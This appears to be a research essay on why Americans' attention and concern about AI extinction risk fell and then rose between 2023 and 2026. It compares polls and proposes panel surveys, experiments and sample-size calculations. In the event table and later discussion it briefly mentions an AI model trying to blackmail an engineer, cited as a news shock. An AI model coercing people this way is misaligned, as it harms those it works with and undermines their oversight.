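Countries debated the costs of AI regulation at different times. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most capable models in the European Union's AI Act, partly to protect their own AI companies. The fight over SB 1047 peaked nine months later. If cost realization caused the decline in attention, the decline should have begun earlier in those three countries than in the United States. If attention declined because shocks became rarer, the decline should have begun at about the same time everywhere, since most of the famous shocks were international.

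Countries also differ in what other news competes for attention. When the extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023, Turkey had held a presidential run-off two days earlier, and Spain's prime minister had called a snap election the day before. If displacement explains the decline in attention, the statement should have got less coverage in those two countries than in similar countries with a quiet week. The warning was the same everywhere, so differences in its importance can't explain such a gap.

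Fetzer and Garg (2025) show that such a study is feasible on a large scale. They measured how media in 123 countries responded to natural disasters elsewhere, using 135 million articles from 466 news sources. Coverage depended strongly on the number of deaths, but earthquakes and wildfires got more attention than floods and droughts. AI shocks probably differ by type in the same way, so an open letter is a poor comparison for a fatal accident.

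However, comparisons of cost debates between countries are weakened because people can follow debates abroad, as when Germans read about SB 1047 or Americans read about the AI Act. News coverage also emphasizes different dangers in different countries. Allaham and colleagues found that social, economic and environmental harms made up a much smaller share of AI-risk coverage in India and Israel than in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa. The same word list could therefore measure somewhat different subjects in each country.

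### How many shocks a test would need

Take the simplest test, which compares the average response to two equal groups of shocks, such as early and late warnings or those in quiet and crowded weeks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ ÷ d)²

shocks, where σ is the standard deviation of responses within a group and d is the difference to detect. The totals for both groups are:

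| Standard deviation of responses | To detect a response half as large | To detect a response 30% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the average response | 32 shocks | 88 shocks |
| 100% of the average response | 126 shocks | 350 shocks |

A usable test therefore needs at least 30 comparable shocks, and more realistically about 100, because news coverage varies so much between events. If the 12 famous AI shocks since 2022 were split evenly into two groups, the test could detect a difference only if the second group's response were about 80 percent smaller, even with the smaller standard deviation. Eisensee and Strömberg had 448 disasters that overlapped with the Olympics, and their estimate of a 5-point drop in coverage still had a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

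Including smaller events would help, but if attention takes three weeks to settle after a shock, 200 weeks can contain fewer than 70 shocks that don't overlap. Adding countries helps much more with testing displacement than with testing fatigue. The same open letter can come out during a busy news week in Spain and a quiet one in Canada, which gives two useful observations about rival news. But if people in both countries have heard the same earlier warnings, the second country adds little evidence about whether people are tired of them.

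## Testing the explanations with surveys and experiments

A survey can record what each respondent expected and had heard, so it can show whether the people who lost interest in AI risk were those who expected to pay for a remedy or those who had heard the most warnings. Counts of articles and searches can't show this. An experiment can go further by changing what randomly chosen people expect or hear and measuring the effect on their interest.

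### Cross-sections and panels

In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers ask a new sample the same question each time, while in a *panel* they reinterview the same people. Cross-sections show only net change, the difference between two totals. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), for example, the share giving each of the three answers about excitement and concern changed by no more than 2 points between 2023 and 2026. Hardly anyone may have changed their mind, or many people may have done so in opposite directions.

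An invented example shows how much a cross-sectional survey can miss. Out of 1,000 people, 400 follow AI news closely, and 240 of them are concerned about extinction. Of the other 600, 160 are concerned. Over the next year, 80 of the concerned followers get tired of the subject and stop both worrying about it and following it. Meanwhile, 80 people who had neither followed the news nor worried start doing both.

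| Share concerned about extinction | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section: people who follow AI news closely at the time | 60% | 60% |
| Cross-section: everyone else | 27% | 27% |
| Panel: people who followed AI news closely in the first survey | 60% | 40% |
| Panel: everyone else | 27% | 40% |

The cross-section shows no change, even when the sample is split by how closely people follow the news, because those who got tired are now counted among the people who follow it less closely. The panel shows a large decline among people who followed the news closely at the start, as the fatigue explanation predicts, and an increase among everyone else.

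Real panels are harder to interpret because people answer inconsistently. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,241 Americans said how much they had heard about AI, once in February or March and again in June or July. The correlation between their two answers was only 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. For some people, the amount they had heard really had changed, but careless answers also look like change. They also move the groups whose first answers were high or low towards the average, much as in the invented example. A third wave helps because people who have really changed will usually give their new answer again.

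Panels measure change more precisely than separate samples because lasting differences between people cancel out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared two full samples and found that opposition to local data centers had risen by 11.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). Among people interviewed both times, it had risen by 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1). Two fresh samples would need nearly twice as many respondents to match that precision.

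### When the survey changes the respondents

Answering a survey can affect how people answer the next one. Someone who has never thought about AI risk may form an opinion because an interviewer asked for one. Asking panel members about extinction every month also gives them a small, repeated warning that the rest of the public doesn't receive. They may then get bored with the questions, which would look like fatigue with AI risk.

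Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, avoided this problem by excluding earlier participants from later waves. They surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and another 1,169 in April and May 2023, and found that people had come to feel more threatened by AI. Because each wave surveyed different people, they couldn't tell whose views had changed.

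Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, propose a compromise for events with a known date. Half the participants answer survey A before the event and an unrelated survey B after it, and the other half take them in the opposite order. Nobody answers the same questions twice, yet both halves consist of people who were willing to take part both times. Researchers could use this design around an international AI summit, but not around an unexpected warning.

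The compromise design needs a large sample. In one set of simulations, Bertoli and colleagues assumed that 20 percent of ordinary panel members repeated their earlier answers, which makes a real change look smaller. The ordinary panel was more accurate with 1,000 people, but the new design was more accurate from about 3,500. When fewer than 10 percent repeated their answers, the ordinary panel was better even with 10,000 people.

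For AI risk, an ordinary panel with some new members in every wave is probably the best design. The explanations differ over who changed, so the study has to follow individuals. If new members answer differently from experienced members with similar backgrounds, the survey itself is probably affecting people.

### Seven questions for every wave

A panel designed to separate the explanations would need to measure seven things each time:

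| Measure | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country today? |
| Concern | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? |
| Policy support | Do you support making AI companies report serious accidents? Do you support a two-year pause in AI development? |
| Perceived cost | If the government slowed AI down, how much would you personally gain or lose? How much would the country? |
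| Past exposure | Which of these warnings about AI have you heard of? |
| Weariness | Do you agree that you are sick of hearing about the dangers of AI? |
| Rival issues | How worried are you about prices? About war? About healthcare? |

The salience question has to come before any mention of AI, or more people will name AI as the most important problem. The list of warnings should include an invented one, to estimate how many people claim to have heard of things they haven't. The two policy questions let researchers compare a cheap remedy with an expensive one.

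Surveys need to ask separately about perceived costs to the respondent and to the country, because people rate AI's risks to themselves and to society very differently. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 Americans how risky AI would be. They found that 49 percent thought it would be "mostly" or "very" risky for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves. If people judge the costs of slowing AI down in the same way, many will expect it to hurt the economy but not themselves.

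The "most important problem" question makes issues compete, so it can't be the only measure of salience. Asking how often people thought about the dangers of AI in the past week would avoid this, since someone can think often about several issues. If AI falls in the ranking while this measure and concern stay the same, other issues have displaced it only in the ranking.

People's own reasons for losing interest would be unreliable, although asking for them would be simpler. Someone who doesn't want to pay for a remedy may sincerely say that the danger was exaggerated. Someone distracted by a war may not have noticed losing interest, and would have to invent a reason when asked. Researchers can get ideas from such answers, but shouldn't use them to choose between the explanations.

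The order in which the answers change is better evidence. Under cost realization, people whose perceived cost rises between the first and second waves should lose interest or concern between the second and third. Under fatigue, weariness should rise before interest or concern falls, mostly among people who had heard the most warnings. Under displacement, interest should fall in people who become more worried about a rival issue, then recover when that worry fades. If all these answers change between the same two waves, the panel can't show which changed first.

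### An experiment with three treatments

Even a good panel survey can miss a hidden cause. For example, people who expect to pay for AI regulation may also work in technology and know more about AI. Random assignment, as in AP-NORC's carbon-fee survey, solves this problem.

A *factorial experiment* randomizes several things at once. To test the explanations for AI risk, it could vary three:

1. **Repeated warnings.** For six days, half the participants read a different news story each day about the dangers of AI. The others read stories about unrelated subjects.
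2. **A stated cost.** On the seventh day, everyone reads about a law that would slow AI development. Half also read that it would cost the average household $20 a month.
3. **A rival issue.** Everyone then sees a page of headlines that includes a new AI warning, and may open as many stories as they like. For half of them, the page leads with dramatic news of a war. The others see minor stories in its place.

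Two versions of each treatment make eight groups. The researcher records whether people open the new warning and how long they read it, then asks about their concern and policy support. Recording what people read matters because displacement involves choosing between stories. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for instance, didn't offer that choice.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
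| Cost realization | People who read about the cost are less likely to open the warning, or are less concerned about AI. |
| Fatigue | People who read the six earlier warnings are less likely to open the new one. |
| Displacement | People who see the war news are less likely to open the warning. |
| Baseline: fewer shocks | All eight groups open the warning about equally often. |

The carbon-fee surveys leave little doubt that a price reduces support for a law, but it is still unclear whether a price also makes people care less about the problem. Similarly, war news will almost certainly draw some readers away from the AI warning. A more interesting result would be that those who skipped the warning were also less concerned a month later, which would support the idea that displacement lowers concern by removing reminders.

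In *Fanning the flames or burning out*, Skurka, Myrick and Yang (2023) tested how people respond to repeated warnings about climate change. In one experiment, people read a threatening news story on each of three consecutive days, and their fear did not wear off. In another, people saw headlines for seven days. Their fear rose, then levelled off after about six exposures, while climate change kept becoming more important to them personally. According to Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences*, participants also became more confident that they could make a difference.

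These results count against the idea that a few days of warnings tire people. But both groups in the seven-day experiment saw headlines about climate change, some more threatening than others. The rise in importance may have come partly from answering questions about the climate every day. Adding a group that reads about something else, as in the design above, would show whether it did.

The larger problem is that the experiment is short. Americans had heard AI warnings for more than a year and a half when concern reached its low point, and a week of reading can't reproduce that. If fear levels off after six exposures, a seven-day experiment might end just before weariness begins. A null result would therefore rule out rapid fatigue but not slow fatigue. Costs raise the same problem, because California's politicians and companies argued over them for months, while a participant reads one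 sentence about them.

Short-term effects can also mislead in the other direction. At a public event at Harvard, 89 people estimated the existential risk from AI before and after the program. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They had chosen to attend, and a poll at the event can't show whether the change lasted. An experiment on AI warnings should therefore question people again some weeks later.

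Dropout could hide fatigue, because participants who find the warnings tedious may quit before the study ends, leaving mostly people with a high tolerance for them. The researcher should compare dropout rates between the groups and invite everyone to the final survey, including people who skipped some of the reading.

### How many people the experiment needs

The formula for comparing two groups of shocks also works for two groups of people. For a yes-or-no answer near 50 percent, the standard deviation σ is 0.5. The number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference is therefore

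n = 15.7 × (0.5 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,570

Detecting a 10-point difference, as large as the whole fall in concern about extinction, would require only about 390 people per group. But if several causes contributed to the fall, each may have had an effect of 5 points or less, which would require larger groups to detect.

*Interactions* require far more people. Suppose that a stated cost lowers concern by 2 points among people who saw minor news and by 7 points among those who saw war news. The interaction is the 5-point difference between those effects, and it would be evidence that a rival issue makes people more sensitive to costs, as might have happened with AI in 2024. Estimating it takes four group averages, each with its own sampling error, so a two-by-two design with only these two treatments needs about 3,140 people per group, or 12,560 in all.

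The eight-group experiment can use the same people to test several effects:

| 5-point effect to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One treatment, averaged over the other two | 393 | about 3,140 |
| Interaction of two treatments | 1,570 | about 12,560 |
| Interaction of all three | 6,280 | about 50,240 |

An affordable study of about 3,000 people could test each explanation separately. Testing whether the causes strengthen one another would take about 12,500 people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined. These totals include only people who finish the study and assume no weighting. With weights as unequal as YouGov's in March 2025, both samples would need to be 85 percent larger.

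### When a warning arrives during a survey

Researchers can sometimes study the effect of a real warning instead of one created for an experiment. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) describes how to do this when an important event happens during a survey, by comparing people interviewed before the event with people interviewed after it. If the timing of each interview was unrelated to the event, the two groups should resemble the groups in an experiment.

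The method depends on two assumptions. *Ignorability* means that people interviewed before and after the event would have given similar answers without it. *Excludability* means that the interview date affects answers only through the event, so no other news or existing trend can explain the difference.

Muñoz and colleagues illustrate the method with the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris on 7 January 2015, which took place during a survey of 1,867 people in France. Satisfaction with the government was 0.88 points higher after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 10. But people interviewed later were also younger, more educated and harder to reach, and fewer of them had voted for the governing party. When Muñoz and colleagues kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack and adjusted for most of the remaining differences, the estimated increase was 1.07 points, but the usable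 sample fell to 301.

Many researchers check these assumptions less carefully. Of 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 compared the characteristics of the two groups, but only six tested whether a fake date before the event also seemed to have an effect. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million such placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods found an effect in more than 10 percent of these tests, when the rate should have been 5 percent. The main causes of these false positives were changes in who was answering and trends already under way.

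For AI, the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 is a possible case. Anthis and colleagues ran an additional survey of 1,099 Americans between May and July 2023, with questions about slowing down and regulating AI. If half of them answered before the statement and half after, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 8.5 points or more, and an uneven split would raise that threshold. Excludability is also doubtful, because Congress was voting that week on a deal to prevent a government default.

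Many people would not have heard of the statement, so the comparison would estimate the effect of living through the week of the warning, which is smaller than the effect of reading it. Muñoz and colleagues suggest testing for exposure by checking whether more respondents name a related problem as the country's most important, but so few people name AI that this check could easily miss real exposure.

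Testing for fatigue requires data on more than one warning, so the best design would be a survey of a random group of people every day for years. The survey would already be running when each new warning came out, so researchers could compare responses to early and late warnings. They could also check whether a warning during a war or an election had less effect than one in a quiet week.

Testing cost realization this way requires knowing who expected to pay before the warning arrived. A cross-section can't identify them, because the warning may have changed how people interviewed afterwards view the cost. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, explores combining the method with panel data. Researchers could use answers from an earlier wave to identify those who expected to pay, then test whether the warning raised their concern while lowering their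 support for a remedy.

### What Annenberg's two waves could support

The Annenberg panel is one of the few existing resources for studying how individuals' views of AI change. It reinterviewed 93 percent of its first-wave respondents, asking the same questions about how much they had heard about AI, how often they used it, how it would affect the country, and whether the government had regulated it enough. But it started too late to capture the fall in concern, and it has no question about extinction, weariness, rival issues or the cost of a remedy.

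Researchers could test whether familiarity with AI makes people less worried. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who are already relaxed about it may use it more. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether people who started using AI between the survey's waves became more positive about it. Annenberg has published one result of this kind, finding that AI use in the first wave did not predict opposition to data centers in the second.

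The panel could also show whether a personal cost changes opinion. In the first wave, 38 percent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs. If opposition to data centers then grew most among these people, that would suggest that a visible bill affects opinion. But a higher utility bill would be a cost of AI itself, so the result would apply only indirectly to cost realization.

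A question about China seems to measure what a remedy might cost, but its published wording is inconsistent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on the first wave gives the subject as relations between the United States and China, while the later report calls the same item "U.S. competition with China". A respondent could expect AI to damage relations with China and still help the United States compete, so anyone using this item needs the original questionnaire.

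Another oddity is that the share who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent in four months, more than sampling error would explain. Summer holidays may be one reason, but the share fell in every age group, including people over 65. Panel members may also have answered differently the second time, which is hard to check without a fresh sample for comparison.

Each wave had two halves with separate dates. In the second wave, 652 people answered between 16 and 28 June and 668 between 7 and 19 July. If Annenberg assigned people to the halves at random, an AI warning in the week between them would have created a natural experiment. The difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a strong reaction.

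A third wave would be the most valuable use of the panel. The first two waves came before the industry's warnings of September 2026 and recorded how much each person had already heard about AI. If fatigue explains the decline in attention, the warnings should have had less effect on people who had heard a great deal than on people who had heard little. With about 300 people in each group, and answers about as stable as before, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 15 points between the two groups' changes. Adding the seven measures to that wave would cost little and would give researchers a baseline before the next large shock.

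## What the AI data support so far

Nobody has run the tests described above on AI risk. The evidence consists of a few polls on concern, very little data on attention, and lists of events people remember. It can still rule out some versions of each explanation, mainly because concern rose again in 2025 while costs and rival issues were still prominent.

### Which came first

This table sorts the events already listed by the dates of YouGov's extinction polls.

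| Interval | Concern | AI shocks | Costs of remedies | Rival issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–November 2023 | 46% to 43% | Hinton's departure, extinction statement, Bletchley summit, Altman's dismissal | Objections to the pause | War in Gaza, from October |
| November 2023–December 2024 | 43% to 36% | None | SB 1047, February to September | War in Gaza, presidential election |
| December 2024–March 2025 | 36% to 37% | DeepSeek | Vance's speech in Paris | None listed |
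| March–June 2025 | 37% to 43% | Blackmail disclosure, Amodei's warning about jobs | Proposed ban on state AI laws | Tariffs, war between Israel and Iran |
| June 2025–April 2026 | 43% to 45% | Superintelligence statement | End of the fight over the ban | Government shutdown, new conflict with Iran |

The only clear fall came in the only interval without a famous AI shock. The baseline explanation of fewer shocks therefore fits the dates at least as well as any of the three explanations, but SB 1047 and the election were in the same interval. A cause picked at random would have a one in five chance of being in that interval, so the match is weak evidence for any of these causes. The list of shocks also leaves out Hinton's repeated warning of October 2024, which a lower threshold would include.

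Opinion had started to move before most of these causes could have acted. Between April and November 2023, the share of Americans who were not very or not at all concerned grew from 40 to 47 percent. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 eleven weeks later, and the war in Gaza was only six weeks old in November. The burst of warnings in the spring came first, followed by five months without a widely known shock. Fatigue and ordinary decay both fit that order, and the polls can't separate them because nobody measured how people responded to each warning.

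The fight over SB 1047 then ended with the governor's veto, and within six weeks the presidential campaign ended too. If the bill's costs or the campaign had been holding concern down, concern should have started to recover without any new AI event. In March 2025 it was 37 percent, one point higher than in December. This is only mild evidence against cost realization and displacement, because the margin of error allows for a real recovery of 6 points, and the new administration gave people plenty of other news to follow.

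Comparing states would better test the cost explanation, since Californians presumably heard the most about SB 1047. YouGov's published tables group California with the rest of the West, so only the firm's raw data could show whether concern fell further in California.

### What the recovery rules out

Americans' concern about AI rose after the events of May 2025, which is hard to explain if they had permanently tired of warnings. The rise could still be compatible with temporary fatigue if a long quiet period had restored people's response, but this is hard to reconcile with the dates.

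The illustrative model of fatigue shows why. Suppose again that each of the three main warnings of spring 2023 cut the response to the next one by 30 percent. If half of this effect wore off every six months, a new warning would have received 88 percent of the full response in December 2024 and 94 percent in late May 2025. If half wore off every two years, the figures would be 53 and 59 percent. Whatever the recovery time, the two dates differ by at most about 8 percentage points. Fatigue strong enough to matter at the low point in December should therefore still have weakened the response the following May.

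A better defence of the fatigue explanation is that the events of 2025 were a new kind of story. People who had tired of letters about extinction might still react to an AI model trying to blackmail an engineer. This is plausible, but it limits fatigue to one type of message. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was a letter of that type, but the polls before and after it are nine months apart, too far apart to show its effect.

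Habituation research also predicts that a response fades sooner the second time. The polls show no sign of this. Nine months after the June 2025 poll, concern had risen slightly to 45 percent, whereas it had fallen by 3 points in the seven months after April 2023. New events may have kept concern up, and the prediction is about attention rather than concern.

The recovery came while politicians were talking more about the costs of regulation, which cost realization in its simplest form did not predict. One possible explanation is that people had begun to notice harm from AI itself. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, so most of the change came from people who had been unsure.

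That reply makes sense, but it changes the hypothesis. Concern would now depend on the balance between the cost of AI and the cost of its remedies, and without separate measurements of both, a defender could explain either a rise or a fall in concern. A defender could also say that federal deregulation had made an expensive remedy unlikely, so people had less reason to play down the danger. In that case concern should have begun to recover after the veto, and the March 2025 poll shows no sign that it did.

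Displacement has a similar problem. *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative* (Oliphant, 2026) reported in July that people were still concerned about the costs of healthcare, housing, food and energy, and that concern about gas prices had risen sharply since January. Concern about extinction had recovered anyway. The obvious explanation is that AI was producing bigger news than in 2024, but then a shortage of big AI stories could explain the earlier fall without competition from other issues.

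### Liberals, conservatives and party cues

The recovery differed sharply by ideology. In September 2026, YouGov found that 61 percent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives, the share went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Even with only 300 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change among liberals would be about 10 points, so chance can't explain a 19-point rise. Liberals made up 27 percent of the sample in a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026). If they make up the same share of the population, their rise would add about 5 points to the national total.

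Much of this gap probably opened during 2026. In YouGov's spring poll, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned, a difference well within the margin of error, while independents were lowest at 38 percent. Party and ideology aren't the same, but they overlap enough that a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives should have produced a gap of more than 4 points between the parties. A few months earlier, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, the gap was 9 points. In a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

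After the industry's warnings in September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That question has no earlier result for comparison, so it can't show how much of the partisan gap was new.

Solution aversion could explain part of the pattern, since conservatives who dislike regulation have a motive to play down a danger that calls for it. However, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 57 percent of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated in the summer of 2026, compared with 62 percent of Democrats. People who want strict rules have little need to deny the problem in order to avoid them. Solution aversion also doesn't explain why liberals became more concerned than they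 were in 2023.

Concern grew more among Democrats than Republicans, whereas fatigue predicts less growth in the group that had heard more about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 81 percent of Democrats had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 72 percent of Republicans. This is modest evidence against fatigue, because the question covered AI in general and worried people may follow the news more closely. Displacement would explain the partisan difference only if other issues had distracted conservatives more than liberals, and there is no obvious reason to think they did.

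*Party cues*, the signals that people take from political leaders they trust or distrust, fit the data better. President Trump's administration promoted AI and removed federal oversight. In the Axios Harris rankings of corporate reputation, Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them and Republicans' views had improved, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent and the overall figure barely changed.

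The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found a reversal, but in views of regulation. Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. That skepticism is about the regulator and may depend more on who was president than on AI. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Republicans had previously been the more concerned party. Since the national figure hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, Republicans must have become less concerned as Democrats became more so, which is what party cues would produce.

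Who gives the warning seems to matter too. Engagious (2026) told focus groups to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The groups were small, but the result is relevant because the warnings of September 2026 also came from industry figures. A warning can evidently be a large shock to one audience and hardly a shock to another, but the combined equation gives each shock a single size.

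Party cues poorly explain the fall, because the parties still had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and were only 3 points apart on extinction in 2025. They also don't explain some of the changes in 2026. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans in a few months, even though a Republican administration was promoting their construction. The rise among Democrats was slightly smaller, from 57 to 69 percent. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

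Republican leaders were sending different signals. Tech Brew (2025) described a split between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but few people thought either party was better at handling it. YouGov found that worry was also growing in Britain around the time of the September warnings, and American party politics is unlikely to have caused that. Party cues probably had more influence on who responded to AI news than on whether anyone did.

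### The polls disagree about young adults

Comparing age groups should be one of the better tests, because younger adults use AI more and have heard more about it. But the surveys give conflicting results for this group.

| Share of each group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, concerned about extinction (YouGov) | 60% | – | 27% | 43% |
| Under 30, AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
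| Under 30, more concerned than excited (Pew) | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 50 to 64, more concerned than excited (Pew) | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

In YouGov's polls, most of the fall was among adults under 30. They are about a fifth of the adult population, so their 33-point drop lowers the national figure by 6 to 7 points. The national figure fell by 9 points between April 2023 and March 2025, which implies a drop of only about 3 points among adults aged 30 or over, and that could be due to chance.

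The two surveys show the most similar national declines, but Gallup's figures lead to the opposite conclusion about who changed their minds. In Gallup's data, the national share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, but among adults under 30 it rose by 6. The whole fall therefore came from adults 30 and over, among whom the share must have dropped by about 13 points.

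The polls asked different questions, and a young person could have stopped fearing extinction while becoming more hostile to AI in general. But the Pew Research Center's results by age resemble Gallup's, so careless answers in YouGov's opt-in panel may account for part of the 33-point fall. If so, concern about extinction fell less than the national figures suggest.

Survey data weaken one argument for cost realization, that young adults lost interest in AI risk because they liked their chatbots and didn't want to give them up. If that were so, they should have become less negative about AI as they used it more. In early 2026, 57 percent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults, yet Gallup and Pew both found that the under-30s had turned against AI faster than any other age group. The pattern doesn't fit fatigue any better, since adults under 30 were also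 the age group most likely to have heard at least a moderate amount about AI (89 percent, according to Annenberg).

Worry about jobs is a more likely reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in Pew's surveys. In Gallup's, it rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. Young people have most of their careers ahead of them, so job loss is a personal worry for them, which extinction may not be.

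Of all the patterns in the data, the steady decline among people aged 50 to 64 looks most like fatigue. It was 12 points in three years, more than sampling error would explain. But these people had heard less about AI than younger adults had, and the share expecting job losses rose from 69 to 72 percent, so they were still thinking about the subject. People of that age also lean Republican, so part of the decline may reflect the change in Republican opinion.

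### Anger as a test of weariness

When Rutgers surveyed Americans about how AI makes them feel, the share who said they were angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in the summer of 2026, and half said they were worried. The first survey included 4,767 people and the latest 5,154, so sampling error can't account for the increase. But both surveys used volunteers, as YouGov's polls do, and a change in who volunteers could explain some of the increase.

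Late 2024 was also when concern about extinction was lowest. If the public had grown weary by then and stayed weary, strong feelings about AI should have remained uncommon. They became more common instead, which counts against lasting fatigue.

However, the Swiss research on Brexit included anger in its definition of issue fatigue, and someone who is sick of hearing about AI might well tell a pollster that it makes them angry. Rutgers describes the emotions as reactions to the technology, which makes this less likely. YouGov's poll of spring 2026 also offers some evidence against fatigue, since 47 percent said they were concerned about advances in AI, 14 percent overwhelmed and only 11 percent indifferent. A weary public should have been more indifferent, though nobody knows how many people would have said they were indifferent in 2023. Rutgers has no survey from that year either, so its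 data can't show whether anger fell before it rose.

The same surveys cast doubt on the idea that familiarity with AI reduces concern. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool grew from 50 to 72 percent between the two Rutgers surveys, and 48 percent of daily users were worried, almost the same share as in the general public. Familiarity could have reduced concern in 2024, when chatbots were still new to many people, but it did not keep concern down as use became more common.

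### Worries about jobs and catastrophe

Workers' worry about their own jobs stayed flat while concern about extinction fell. This counts against displacement within AI, in which worry about one AI risk replaces worry about another. Other repeated questions also count against it.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about extinction (YouGov) | 46% | 36% | 37% | 45% |
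| Workers concerned AI could make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |
| Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 35% | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| AI will lead to fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 56% | 70% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | – | 64% | – | 71% |

The 2023 and 2025 extinction figures are from April and March, and YouGov's 2024 figure for workers is from March.

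Quinnipiac's figure for workers was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. By 2026 every figure in the table had risen, although one rose by only a point.

YouGov found in spring 2026 that 81 percent of Democrats, 79 percent of Republicans and 70 percent of independents were concerned about AI replacing human jobs. The three groups ranked in the same order on concern about extinction. Three groups are too few to establish much, but this match would be less likely if there were a strong trade-off between the two worries.

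A growing dislike of AI could raise concern on every survey question at once and hide a small trade-off between worries. But the data center figures suggest that AI worries don't always rise together. Annenberg's panel turned sharply against local data centers in 2026, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country changed by only 2 points, well within the margin of error. The figures also don't clearly show that growing opposition to data centers reduced general pessimism about AI.

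In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone could have been very worried about both, so this ranking is not evidence that one fear displaced the other.

### How the explanations stand

The evidence is much thinner for attention than for concern, so the two need separate verdicts.

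| Explanation | Attention | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cost realization | Untested | Weak |
| Lasting fatigue | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Fatigue that wears off | Untested | Possible, but little evidence |
| Displacement by other issues | Plausible | Weak |
| Displacement within AI | Untested | Unlikely |
| Baseline: fewer shocks | Plausible | Best fit to the dates |

No count has yet shown that attention to AI risk fell after 2023, so any explanation for a fall in attention is conditional on there having been one. Displacement by other issues is more plausible for attention because the pandemic studies found that attention to climate change fell sharply while concern changed little. The argument is borrowed from another subject, but it is fairly good. Lasting fatigue is doubtful because searches for "AI regulation" surged in August 2025.

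The baseline best explains the data on concern, mainly because it requires so little. It accounts for a fall during a quiet year and a rise after new shocks. It can't explain why liberals responded to later events and conservatives didn't, and it would lose its advantage if a fair list of events showed that 2024 was not a quiet year. Cost realization keeps a weak rating rather than a lower one because its main prediction is about policy support, and no poll series asked the same question about AI remedies in both 2023 and 2024. Support for an expensive remedy could have collapsed in those years without pollsters detecting it.

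Further statistical analysis of the same polls would not help, because the combined equation has six coefficients and seven polls give only six pairs of consecutive results. An equation with as many coefficients as observations can fit almost any data perfectly, including data unrelated to costs, fatigue or rival issues.

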